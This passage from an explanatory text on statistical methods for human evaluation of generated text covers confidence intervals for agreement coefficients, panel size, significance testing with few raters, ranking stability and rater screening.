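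The approximation also fails when there are very few disagreements. If two raters disagree on one item in 20 and chance agreement is 50%, the interval for kappa is 0.71 to 1.09, although kappa cannot exceed 1. If they disagree on none, the standard error is 0, which wrongly implies that 20 items are enough to determine kappa exactly.

Fleiss' kappa has its own standard error, which is suitable only for testing whether the true value is zero. Many researchers misuse it to build confidence intervals. Zapf and colleagues simulated panels whose true values lay between 0.40 and 0.93 and checked how often these intervals contained the true value. In most cases, the 95% intervals contained it well under 95% of the time, even with 1,000 items. When four pathologists classified 50 breast cancer samples by estrogen receptor status, Fleiss' kappa was 0.88. The standard error gave an interval of 0.76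 to 0.99, while a bootstrap gave 0.65 to 1.00.

### How to bootstrap over items

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data instead of relying on a formula. For a panel that has scored 200 unrelated items, the steps are:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the 200, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will come up twice or more, and others not at all.
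2. Keep all the raters' scores for each drawn item together.
3. Calculate the coefficient again from this new sample, including the chance term.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
5. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

The summaries in the invented study come in related pairs, because A and B summarized the same 100 articles. A difficult article may cause disagreement about both of its summaries, so the team should draw 100 articles and keep each pair of summaries together.

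Zapf and colleagues tested this procedure with 50, 100 and 200 items and with 3, 5 and 10 raters. Coverage was close to 95% for both Fleiss' kappa and alpha. It was somewhat lower with three raters than with five or ten, and it improved with more items. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends Zapf and colleagues' free script for Fleiss' kappa.

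Other versions of the bootstrap are less dependable. Krippendorff's algorithm for alpha draws entries from the coincidence table instead of whole items, and it holds the expected disagreement fixed. Zapf's team found that the algorithm's "95%" intervals had a median coverage of 60% with 100 items. *krippendorffsalpha* reports 74% coverage for the version in two common R packages. An author who uses standard software can therefore report an interval that is far too narrow. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) resamples single scores, where each "rater" is one run of a language model. An item can then lose some of its scores while others count twice, so the interval no longer clearly shows how the result might change with other items.

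Even a bootstrap that resamples whole items understates the uncertainty when there are very few items. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, simulated small data sets of 64 scores, such as 16 items with four raters. Resamples from so few items contain many duplicates, so they vary less than new data would. Hughes recommends a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and estimates the uncertainty from how much the coefficient changes.

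One of Hughes's examples has 12 items and four raters, with a few scores missing. The usual estimate of alpha is 0.74, with a bootstrap interval of 0.46 to 1.00. The jackknife interval, around a slightly different estimate, is 0.23 to 0.95. Most of the disagreement comes from one item, on which all four raters gave different answers. Without that item, alpha rises to 0.86. The two intervals differ much less in an example with two radiologists who graded 47 scans, where the bootstrap gives 0.944 to 0.984 and the jackknife gives 0.933 to 0.983.

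Resampling cannot add disagreements that the data lack. In the *Alice* data from Rehman and colleagues, one rater accepted all 30 statements and the other accepted 29. About 36% of bootstrap samples would omit the disputed statement, leaving kappa undefined. Kappa would be 0 in all the others, so the interval would run from 0 to 0 and look perfectly precise.

Percentage agreement has the same problem when raters agree on everything, because every resample then shows 100%. For proportions, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding one invented success and one invented failure before resampling. In its simulations, this gave acceptable coverage at every sample size.

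### Other texts and other people

All of these intervals indicate only how far the coefficient might move if the same raters judged other texts. They do not cover the effect of having other people judge the same texts, because the same three people appear in every bootstrap sample. The jackknife has the same limit. Its model assumes that scores vary between items and by independent errors, and has no term for a rater who is always strict or always careless.

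A coefficient from three raters is more fragile than you would expect from the number of scores. Three raters, Ana, Ben and Cleo, form three pairs, but the three pairwise values are not independent. If Ana agrees with Ben on 90% of items and with Cleo on 90%, then Ben and Cleo must agree on at least 80%, since they can differ only where one of them differs from Ana.

Each rater also belongs to two of the three pairs. Suppose kappa is 0.60 for Ana and Ben but 0.20 for both pairs that include Cleo. The average is 0.33, and a reader who sees only the average would conclude that the whole panel agreed poorly. If the team had hired someone like Ana instead of Cleo, the average might have been 0.60. One unusual rater affects two of the three pairs in a panel of three, four of the ten pairs in a panel of five, and nine of the 45 pairs in a panel of ten.

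*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for alpha in a study of replacing one human rater with a language model. To a first approximation, replacing one rater changes alpha by an amount inversely proportional to the number of raters.

Bootstrapping over raters as well hardly works with only three. Of the 27 equally likely ways to draw three raters with replacement, 21 include the same rater at least twice. That rater agrees perfectly with their own copy, which inflates the coefficient.

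The alternative is a statistical model, such as the one behind ICC(2,1), that treats the raters as a sample from a larger population. This makes the question explicit, but three people provide little information about a population. If strictness is normally distributed across raters, a 95% interval for its variance with three raters runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times the estimate. With ten, it runs from about half to a little over three times the estimate. Scoring more items does not narrow these intervals, because it only measures the same raters more precisely.

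### What happens when a threshold meets a noisy coefficient

Some teams use the coefficient to decide whether to keep their raters. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), three people rated explanations that language models had written for 200 examples. The team checked alpha during the rating and, if alpha was below 0.3, hired new raters to redo the work. For the common-sense questions, the paper reports seven alphas, between 0.365 and 0.668. A team that applies such a rule consistently will never report an alpha below 0.3, however poorly people agree on the task.

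A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose each panel has a true alpha and the estimate varies around it with a standard error of 0.10. That is roughly the precision of two raters with 90 items and evenly split answers. The team keeps every panel that scores at least 0.3:

| True alpha | Share of panels that pass | Average alpha reported by those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16% | 0.35 |
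| 0.25 | 31% | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 50% | 0.38 |
| 0.35 | 69% | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 84% | 0.43 |

Nearly a third of panels with a true alpha of 0.25 pass, and the same share of panels with a true alpha of 0.35 fail. The reported value is too high on average in every row, because screening removes panels whose alpha came out low by chance. The bias is largest for panels with the lowest true alpha. If new raters are better than the ones they replace, part of the rise in alpha is real, but the final coefficient does not show how much. The team can find out by having the accepted panel score new items and reporting only the alpha from those.

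Researchers who label text for other purposes follow a similar routine. Two people label a sample, and if kappa is too low, they discuss their disagreements, revise the definitions and try another sample. Once kappa passes the threshold, each of them labels part of the remaining data alone. Eagan, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *Can We Rely on IRR?*, concluded that more than 97% of the relevant articles in four journals on learning research appeared to work this way. They simulated the routine with a threshold of 0.65 and samples of 20 to 800 items. The rate of false passes stayed below 5% in only 4 of 42 conditions, all with at least 400 items and a label that applied to at least a fifth of them.

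A follow-up paper, *Testing the Reliability of Inter-Rater Reliability* (Eagan, Brohinsky and colleagues, 2020), found the same problem with four other agreement measures. When a label applied to 5% of items and the measured kappa met a threshold of 0.7, the true kappa was below that threshold in 34% of samples with 40 items, 15% with 200 and 6% with 800. These shares depend on the mixture of good and poor raters in the simulation, where true kappas ranged from 0.30 to 1.00.

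He, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen’s Kappa*, object that these simulations count a true kappa of 0.69 as just as serious an error as one of 0.30. They instead fixed the true value and calculated how often a sample would pass:

| Items | True kappa 0.55, threshold 0.6 | True kappa 0.50, threshold 0.6 | True kappa 0.70, threshold 0.8 |
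|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 31% | 20% |
| 60 | 32% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | 27% | 12% | 6% |
| 200 | 19% | 5% | 2% |
| 400 | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |

They are right that mistaking a kappa of 0.55 for 0.60 seldom matters, and that 60 items are usually enough to detect much worse agreement. When the true kappa is 0.40, only 3.5% of 60-item samples reach 0.6. Their case for tolerating error rates of up to 20% is weaker. They take that figure from power analysis, where it is the accepted risk of missing a real effect. Passing a poor panel is more like a false positive, for which the usual limit is 5%.

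Their table also covers only one attempt, but the routine allows several. If the discussions change nothing, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 44% with 60 items and a true kappa of 0.50.

A safer rule is to require that the lower end of the interval be above the threshold. This is hard to meet with few items: two raters with 50 items and evenly split answers would need an observed kappa of about 0.54 to rule out a true value of 0.3. The follow-up by Eagan and colleagues recommends a related test, Shaffer's rho, which simulates many data sets with true agreement below the threshold, draws a sample from each, and counts how often the sample's coefficient is higher than the observed one. If this is rare, researchers can be fairly confident that true agreement is above the threshold. The test covers one sample, so a team that keeps trying until it passes still needs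 to account for the number of attempts.

### How many items and raters are enough

A team can use the standard error to calculate the minimum number of items it needs for a chosen margin of error. To estimate kappa to within 0.1 when the raters agree on 75% of items and chance agreement is 50%, it needs 289 items judged by both raters, well above the median overlap of 190 in recent papers. The number rises steeply when most answers are the same, so a team needs more items as systems improve and raters accept more of their outputs. In the example where each rater accepted 94% of outputs, the fuller formula gives a minimum of nearly 1,300 items.

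Such formulas require a guess at the answer before the study begins, and small slips in using them have large effects. He, Leng and colleagues use one by Bloch and Kraemer:

*N* = *z*² × (1 + α)(3 − α) / (4(1 − α) *p*(1 − *p*))

Here α is the lowest acceptable alpha, *z* expresses the confidence level, and they describe *p* as the probability of agreement by chance. With α = 0.8 and *p* = 0.17, they enter *z* = 0.95 and get 32 items. But *z* should be the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence. The usual one-sided value of 1.645 gives 95 items, and the two-sided value of 1.96 gives 135.

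They then multiply by 2.5, citing evidence that 40% of a data set is enough to estimate agreement, and conclude that a study needs at least 80 items. Starting from 95 instead of 32, the same calculation gives about 240. The 40% rule is doubtful because precision depends mainly on the number of items, not on their share of the data. When Eagan and colleagues repeated their simulation with data sets of 1,000 items, false passes again fell below 5% only in some conditions where raters labelled at least 400 items.

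Three raters are so common that some authors treat the number as a rule. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026), in which three linguists judged synthetic speech, calls three "the practical minimum" for a stable alpha without citing evidence. Its intervals differ greatly in width, though all are based on three raters. Alpha was 0.60 (interval 0.40 to 0.77) for emotional tone, with 46 recordings, and 0.71 (0.61 to 0.80) for speaking rate, with 128. These alphas are probably too high, because the team favored recordings on which the linguists agreed when it reduced the data to a balanced set.

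Alpha itself needs only two raters. What a third adds can be calculated for ICC(1,1), which closely resembles alpha with the interval distance. With *n* items, *k* raters per item and a true value of ρ, the standard large-sample approximation is:

variance of the estimate = 2(1 − ρ)²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)² / (*k*(*k* − 1)(*n* − 1))

It assumes normally distributed scores and independent errors. For a true value of 0.5, the 95% margins are:

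| Raters | 50 items | 190 items |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.21 | ±0.11 |
| 3 | ±0.16 | ±0.08 |
| 5 | ±0.13 | ±0.07 |
| 10 | ±0.11 | ±0.06 |

A third rater narrows the coefficient's margin of error by about a quarter, and each further rater narrows it by less. Three raters is not a threshold, and two raters with 190 items give a narrower margin than five with 50.

Three raters per item can still be a good choice when a team can collect only a fixed number of scores. Under the same approximation, the most precise design has about 1 + 1/ρ raters per item, where ρ is the true value of the coefficient. That is three raters when ρ is 0.5, two when it is 0.8 and five when it is 0.25, so subjective criteria are better scored by more raters on fewer items. The same people need not rate every item. If a team spreads the scores over 20 people, with three for each item, the margin of error for other texts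 stays about the same, and the coefficient depends much less on any one person's habits.

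## What low agreement means for comparing systems

An agreement coefficient measures how far raters agree on individual scores, but a comparison of systems uses averages, which can be stable even when raters often disagree. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) measured both agreement and the stability of the averages on the same data. The study used 100 news articles, each with a reference summary and summaries from four programs published between 2017 and 2020. Sixty crowd workers each judged all five summaries of five articles, so each article had three raters. The study had four versions, in which workers judged either coherence or repetition and either scored the summaries from 1 to 7 or ranked them.

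Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.43, too low by his standard for even a tentative conclusion. Steen and Markert then randomly split the judgments into two halves that shared no raters and no articles, and correlated the systems' average scores in one half with those in the other. Over 1,000 splits, the average correlation was between 0.91 and 0.98.

It helped that each half of the study had about 30 raters, many more than the usual three, and that the systems differed widely in coherence. Their averages ranged from 3.52 to 5.25, and gaps of that size largely determine a correlation over five systems. The study could not separate the two middle systems, which averaged 4.17 and 4.33.

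### How averaging raises reliability

Let *r* be the reliability of one rater's score, as measured by the ICC, so that a share 1 − *r* of the variance is noise. If raters' errors are independent, averaging over *k* raters divides the noise by *k* and leaves the real differences alone. This leads to the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910:

reliability of the average = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

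When *r* is 0.3, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.9/1.6, or 0.56. With five raters it is 0.68, and with ten it is 0.81.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who use only averaged scores should report the reliability of the averages. They define k-rater reliability as the agreement between two repetitions of a study, calculated from the averages of *k* raters rather than single scores. They twice repeated a well-known study in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 pairs of words. Alpha between the two repetitions was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The Spearman-Brown formula, applied to just two ratings per pair, closely predicted how alpha rose as more ratings were averaged.

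Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the single-rater figure and the figure for averaged ratings, since the single-rater figure still indicates how well the rating process works. They leave open whether labels such as "substantial" should apply to averages. They know of no equivalent formula for majority votes, but a team can always measure the reliability of votes by repeating the study.

The formula has two limits. It treats the effect of any habit that all raters share as a real difference, so a panel that rewards length can have a reliability of 0.9. It also covers only the scores of individual items. A team may know each summary's quality fairly well and still be unsure whether B beats A, because the certainty of that comparison depends on which kinds of disagreement remain after averaging over both raters and articles.

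### Which disagreements affect the comparison

Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, separates the sources of variation in a set of scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that applies the theory to language models as raters, distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of the items, from absolute error, which also includes shifts in all the scores. A strict rater who scores every summary one point lower than other people do adds only a shift. If that rater scores both A and B, their averages fall equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. The difficulty of an article cancels in the same way when both systems summarize it.

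Three sources of variation do not cancel:

- Some articles suit A and others suit B (item by system).
- Some raters prefer A's style and others prefer B's (rater by system).
- Individual scores vary for other reasons, such as a lapse of attention (error).

If *k* raters all score both systems' outputs on the same *N* articles, then:

variance of the difference = 2 V(item by system) / *N* + 2 V(rater by system) / *k* + 2 V(error) / (*N k*)

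Each V is a variance, and the square root of the total is the standard error of the difference. For the invented study, suppose the three variances are 0.3, 0.04 and 0.6, and that B's true lead is the 0.2 points that the team measured:

| Articles | Raters | Part from items | Part from raters | Part from error | Standard error | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0267 | 0.0040 | 0.19 | 15% |
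| 1,000 | 3 | 0.0006 | 0.0267 | 0.0004 | 0.17 | 11% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0060 | 0.0080 | 0.0012 | 0.12 | 5% |

The smallest of the three variances adds the most to the standard error, because the team divides it only by the number of raters. Adding articles does not average out the tastes of a small panel, so with three raters the standard error stays above 0.16 however many articles they read. The design in the third row is more precise than the one in the second, even though it collects only 2,000 scores instead of 6,000.

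The team could also spread the original 600 scores over 300 articles by having each of 30 raters read ten articles that no one else reads. The standard error would fall to 0.09, making this design twice as precise as the original, but the team could not report an agreement coefficient because no two people would score the same summary.

Agreement and precision can fail to move together in other ways. The next table shows the effect of changing one variance at a time, with three raters and 100 articles throughout. The calculations assume that the articles are equally difficult, and the formula for ICC(2,1) leaves out the small gap between the systems.

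| Change | ICC(2,1) | Standard error of B's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Raters differ in strictness (variance 0.5) | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The error variance is half as large | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Raters differ more in which system they prefer (variance 0.16) | 0.28 | 0.34 |

An agreement coefficient calculated over single summaries is a poor guide to how far a small panel can be trusted to rank two systems. Differences in strictness lower the coefficient without harming the comparison, and more careful scoring raises it considerably but barely improves the comparison. When raters have stronger personal preferences for one system, the standard error nearly doubles, while the coefficient drops by only 0.04.

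### Significance tests that ignore the raters

Many researchers test whether a lead is statistically significant, meaning that a lead that large would arise less than 5% of the time if the systems were equally good. The common tests assume that scores are independent. In the invented study, a paired t-test (a standard test for differences between matched scores) would treat the data as 300 independent comparisons and give a standard error of 0.08 instead of 0.19. B's lead of 0.2 would then look significant. If the systems were equally good, the test would still find a significant difference about 42% of the time.

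Steen and Markert obtained nearly the same figure from simulations based on real scores. They fitted a statistical model to their coherence and repetition data, set the differences between systems to zero, and simulated studies of 100 articles with three judgments per summary. With three raters in total, standard tests found a false difference in about 40% of these studies. With 60 raters, the error rate was still about 3 percentage points above the intended 5%.

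Readers often cannot tell how serious this problem is in a given paper, because a description such as "100 summaries with three judgments each" may mean three raters or 300. Steen and Markert found that only 26 of 95 summarizer evaluations published from 2017 to 2019 described the full design, and in nearly all of those 26, a few people judged everything.

The problem also affects much larger panels. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all labelled for safety. They drew artificial panels from these labels and simulated two models, one that answered as people did and one that gave the same kinds of answers with 30% of them changed at random. They then calculated p-values, the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equal. One version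 of the simulation kept each drawn rater's own labels across all the conversations, while the other drew raters again for each conversation, which hides their personal habits.

With 5,000 labels, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored raters' habits and 0.045 when it included them. When only 20% of the answers differed, 25,000 labels were enough for a significant difference if the simulation ignored these habits, but 50,000 were not enough if it included them. On comments that groups of raters had labelled for toxicity in batches of 20, including the habits raised the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. These results come from safety and toxicity labels and simulated models, so the exact numbers don't carry over to ratings of text quality, but the error is in the same direction as in Steen and Markert's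 simulation.

One remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between raters and between articles along with the difference between systems. A simpler check is to calculate B's lead separately for each rater. Suppose it is 0.5 for Ana, 0.3 for Ben and −0.2 for Cleo. The average is 0.2, but these three numbers give a 95% interval of −0.70 to 1.10 for the average lead among other raters of the same articles. The interval includes zero, so the three raters' scores don't establish which system other raters would prefer on average.

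### How large a difference a small panel can detect

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a significant difference when a real one exists. If B's true lead is 0.2 and the standard error is 0.19, power is about 18%. A measured lead would have to be at least 0.38 to be significant, so any significant result in B's favor would show a lead at least 1.9 times the true one.

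Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that small studies were typical. They collected 117 comparisons on rating scales from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of the experiments, raters judged 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. To estimate statistical power, they fitted mixed-effects models to several large sets of ratings of translations, dialogue and other generated text, then used those models to simulate new studies.

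With the variances typical of these data sets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power to detect only differences of about 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, four times B's lead. B's lead equals 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, and detecting a difference that small took ten or more raters for 100 items, even with unusually low variances.

The formula for the variance of a difference gives a similar answer. If the published variances describe differences between two systems, the standard error in the typical setting is 0.068. Under that reading, a difference must be about 0.19, or 2.8 standard errors, to reach 80% power. The raters' preferences for particular systems account for 86% of the variance. The ratings are several years old, and current systems may well be closer together, so a small study would be even less likely to detect the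 difference.

For the invented study, 100 articles are too few for 80% power, however many raters score them. With 300 articles, the team would need 28 raters who each read everything, for a total of 16,800 scores. If each person read a different set of ten articles instead, 51 raters and 1,020 scores would be enough. Recruiting and training 51 people would take time and money, and the calculation assumes that they would be as careful as the original three.

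*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) examined machine translation evaluations that test the results partway through and stop early if the difference between systems is already clear. Stopping early saved up to 18% of the cost at the statistical power typical of such evaluations at the time, but a notable increase in power still required a larger budget.

### Studies of ranking stability

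Several teams have directly measured how often a repeated evaluation ranks systems in the same order. Many report Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. Without ties, a tau of 0.68 means the rankings agree on 84% of the pairs of systems.

In *Better than Random*, Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the choice of texts changes how systems rank. They reanalyzed human scores for 137 systems in 16 data sets, covering summaries, translations, dialogue, stories and captions. For each data set, they drew five random samples of the items and ranked the systems on each. The ranking changed between samples in 14 of the 16 data sets. For the SummEval coherence scores, the rankings from three random samples had a tau of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.33 with the ranking on the full data.

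Across all the data sets and criteria, tau averaged 0.68 for random samples and 0.83 when the team used automatic metrics to choose items that covered the range of quality with little repetition. A single swap between two nearly equal systems counts as a changed ranking, so the figure of 14 in 16 is less alarming than it sounds. But the same people scored the texts throughout, so the analysis leaves out the instability that comes from changing raters.

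*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) varied which rater scored which text. Professional translators marked errors in 181 documents translated by 15 systems from English into German and by 13 from English into Chinese. For each document, three of them judged every translation, drawn from a pool of seven raters for German and six for Chinese. The team simulated smaller studies by selecting some of these ratings.

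Riley and colleagues simulated pairs of studies with the same design and measured stable ranking probability, the share of pairs in which every significant difference between systems in the first study has the same direction in the second. They chose such a strict measure because many of the systems were far apart in quality, and almost any study would rank those correctly.

Stability improved most when the same person rated all the translations of a document. For German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations to raters without restriction. It keeps differences in raters' strictness, or a rater's dislike of a certain kind of document, from affecting the comparison. When a study had not assigned raters this way, adjusting each person's scores to the same average and spread recovered part of the lost stability.

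Agreement on single items can be a misleading guide to agreement on systems. In the same data, the Chinese raters agreed less than the German raters on individual documents but more on the systems overall. When two raters ranked the systems on a single document, tau averaged 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. When Riley and colleagues ranked the systems over all the documents that both raters had scored, tau was 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese.

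For a fixed number of ratings, collecting one rating per translation on twice as many documents gave more stable rankings than collecting two ratings per translation. Steen and Markert reached the same conclusion for summaries. Both results are about how to divide the ratings, so neither is a reason to hire fewer raters. The simulated studies by Riley and colleagues all drew on the same six or seven professionals, so rankings would probably be less stable if a study were repeated with entirely new raters.

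A team that compares systems by their average quality scores doesn't need an accurate score for each text, so it can use its budget to cover more texts. It needs more ratings per item if it judges a model by how well its answers match the human answers to each item, because one rating is weak evidence of how people in general would answer. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated this second kind of evaluation, with items such as social media comments, in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They found that five to ten ratings per item were often too few, and that up to 100 ratings on fewer items could be a better use of the same budget.

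"Stability" may refer to different measurements in different papers. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) compares translations by recent systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4. It ranks the systems on 10% to 90% of the data and correlates each ranking with the one from the full data. Because the smaller set is part of the larger one, the two rankings would resemble each other even if the scores were random. *STABLEVAL* (2026) defines stability as getting the same ranking from different subsets of the raters, which is closer to what a reader of a three-rater study needs to know.

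Few studies have enough raters to measure well how many a stable ranking needs. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), in which people compared synthetic speech in Indian languages, is an exception. It took about 100 to 200 raters, depending on the number of systems, for the ranking to correlate at 0.95 or more with the full panel's. With 200 raters, adding sentences beyond a certain point narrowed the intervals but hardly made the ranking more stable. Listeners may differ more about voices than readers do about summaries, so these numbers are not a target for text.

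### Whether low agreement is a fault

Researchers also disagree about whether raters of generated text should be expected to agree. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, reviewed 135 papers from conferences on text generation. Only 24 reported agreement, and most of the values were below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.67. They argue that people legitimately differ in how they understand and judge language, and they reject the usual conclusion that the instructions were poor or the raters careless and that most of the data should be thrown out. Two readers can hold different and equally valid views of whether a text is fluent, and a system that writes for the public has to cope with both.

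They therefore propose reporting a correlation coefficient alongside the agreement coefficient. Their main example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, but the correlation, measured by Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second consistently gave higher scores than the first, and the third gave higher scores than the second. The experts applied different standards but put the descriptions in almost the same order.

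Krippendorff had objected to this use of correlation decades earlier. Correlation measures how well one rater's scores predict the other's, so it can be perfect even if one rater always scores two points lower, but reliability requires the same scores. His objection is decisive when the scores themselves matter, as when a team discards every summary that scores below 3. It is much weaker when the same raters score both systems, because a constant difference in strictness then cancels out in the comparison.

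The argument would still hold if the gap between 0.52 and 0.98 were smaller, and part of that gap probably comes from the choice of coefficients. Fleiss' kappa treats near misses as full disagreements, so a weighted coefficient would probably have been higher. Gamma ignores every pair of items that either rater scored equally. Suppose two people judge ten questions, and one rejects a single question while the other rejects that one and three more. Gamma is 1, but Cohen's kappa is 0.29. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlations. One of their examples is a pilot study in which three native speakers had perfect gamma for fluency, but it had only ten items.

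Their argument also doesn't justify a small panel. If people legitimately prefer different styles, some will prefer A and others B, and three raters are too few to average out that variation. The more a team attributes disagreement to taste, the more raters it needs to say which system readers prefer.

In a given study, a team can gather evidence on why its raters disagree. The likely results are:

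| Check | Careless raters | Unclear instructions | Differences in taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people score the same texts again later | Scores change | Scores may change or stay the same | Scores mostly stay the same |
| Raters review their scores and give reasons | They withdraw many scores | They revise scores once they learn what the question meant | They stand by their scores |
| The team rewrites the instructions and tries new texts | Agreement stays low | Agreement rises | Agreement stays low |

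Amidei and colleagues tried the last check in their pilot study. They revised the instructions over several rounds of discussion, but some of the disagreement remained. A team can do the first check with little extra work by repeating a few texts within the task. *Contrastive ESA* reports how much raters agree with their own earlier scores and with each other's.

In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, and explained each choice. The pairs came from a collection on which earlier labellers had disagreed. When the four reviewed their own labels and explanations, they found errors in 188 of the pairs, or 37.6%. Some disagreement remained after the review. The data therefore contained both mistakes and real differences of interpretation, and the original labels alone would not have been enough to tell them apart.

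In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), people looked for arguments with an unstated part. Alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 between batches of text, under the same instructions. The batches with high and low agreement did not differ in topic, but different people had labelled them, so the gap may have come from the raters. Researchers who saw only one batch could have blamed the task for a low alpha or credited the instructions for a high one.

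*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found, in a case study of labelling, that much of the disagreement came from the stable habits of particular people and from pairs who consistently agreed or disagreed with each other. The paper interprets this as systematic human variation, not random noise. Stable habits are evidence against carelessness, since a careless rater would be unlikely to repeat the same pattern. They are weaker evidence of legitimate taste, because a rater who misreads the question on the first day will keep misreading it, and only asking for reasons would reveal the mistake.

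## How raters are tested and filtered

Some raters don't read the texts, some misunderstand the question, and some can't judge the answer even when they try. Screening is any rule that admits, excludes or down-weights raters based on signs of these problems. The table lists the usual methods in the order researchers apply them during a study.

| Method | Evidence | Decision | Fault it can detect |
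|---|---|---|---|
| Platform records | Country, tasks completed, share of work approved | Who may apply | Inexperience, a history of rejected work |
| Qualification test | Answers to questions with gold answers | Who joins the panel | Misunderstanding, weak judgment |
| Attention checks | Answers that a reader can hardly get wrong | Who stays | Not reading |
| Trial period | A longer batch of work | Who gets the main task | Giving up, careless work |
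| Reading time | Time spent on each item | Whose work counts | Answering before reading |
| Repeated and damaged items | Differences between paired scores | Whose work counts | Random or uniform scoring |
| Comparison with other raters | Scores on shared items | Whom to drop | Unusual scoring, whatever its cause |
| Statistical model | All scores on shared items | How much weight each rater gets | Answers unrelated to the inferred right ones |

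### Platform records

The easiest way to screen raters is by their existing work records. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website, researchers can limit a task to workers with a certain history. For *UniSumEval*, a benchmark of machine-written summaries, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) required at least 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 95%. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for people who could evaluate summaries well, and admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

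A worker's approval rate depends on how carefully earlier employers checked the work, and that work may have had nothing to do with reading. Of the 200 workers who met all three of Zhang's conditions and took the next test, 62 failed a check that only required them to read an instruction.

### Training and qualification tests

Zhang and colleagues trained workers on six criteria, with good and bad examples of each, and had them restate the instructions in their own words. The workers then read three articles, each with one summary, and answered yes or no on every criterion. The researchers compared these 18 answers with their own and accepted workers who made at most one mistake.

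Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *RANKGEN*, set an easier pass mark of 80%, which about half of the applicants reached. They recruited mainly English teachers and writers to compare passages by two older language models, GPT-2 and T5. Each applicant first saw 20 pairs of passages and had to pick the one in each pair that really continued a given text, while the other came from elsewhere in the same document.

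How well such a test works depends on its length and its pass mark. Suppose the team in the invented study asks ten yes-or-no questions and requires eight right answers. There are 1,024 equally likely ways to guess. Of these, 45 produce exactly eight right answers, ten produce nine and one produces ten, so a guesser passes 56 times in 1,024, or 5.5% of the time. For a person who answers each question correctly with probability *p*:

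chance of passing = 45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

The next table compares this test with the two published ones. It treats the answers as independent, which is doubtful when six of them are about the same summary.

| Chance of a right answer | 8 of 10 needed | 16 of 20 needed | 17 of 18 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 75% | 53% | 41% | 4% |
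| 90% | 93% | 96% | 45% |
| 95% | 99% | over 99% | 77% |

The ten-question test is good at stopping guessers but poor at separating mediocre raters from good ones. A rater who is right 75% of the time passes more than half the time. Retakes weaken the test further, since a guesser with five attempts has about a 25% chance of passing at least once. The strict 18-question test excludes nearly all mediocre raters, but also more than half of those who are right 90% of the time.

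Workers can also pass a strict test by luck. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 138 workers passed the attention check. On the 18 questions that followed, eight of them made no mistakes and 18 made one, and these 26 passed. If all 138 had been equally able, each with an 84% chance of answering a question correctly, about six would have made no mistakes and about 21 would have made one. The workers probably did differ in ability, but these results don't show that the 26 who passed were better than the rest. A second test with new questions would have helped to show whether they were.

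An exam's questions matter as much as its pass mark. *Milimili* (2023) collected translations from crowd workers and first gave the people who checked them an exam with five correct translations and five wrong ones. Of the wrong ones, two were translations of a different sentence, one was in the wrong language, and two were word-for-word renderings from a dictionary. The pass mark was eight, so a person could accept both word-for-word renderings, the errors that take the most skill to notice, and still pass. The even split was a good choice because someone who answers "good" every time gets only five. If nine of the ten translations had been correct, that person would have passed.

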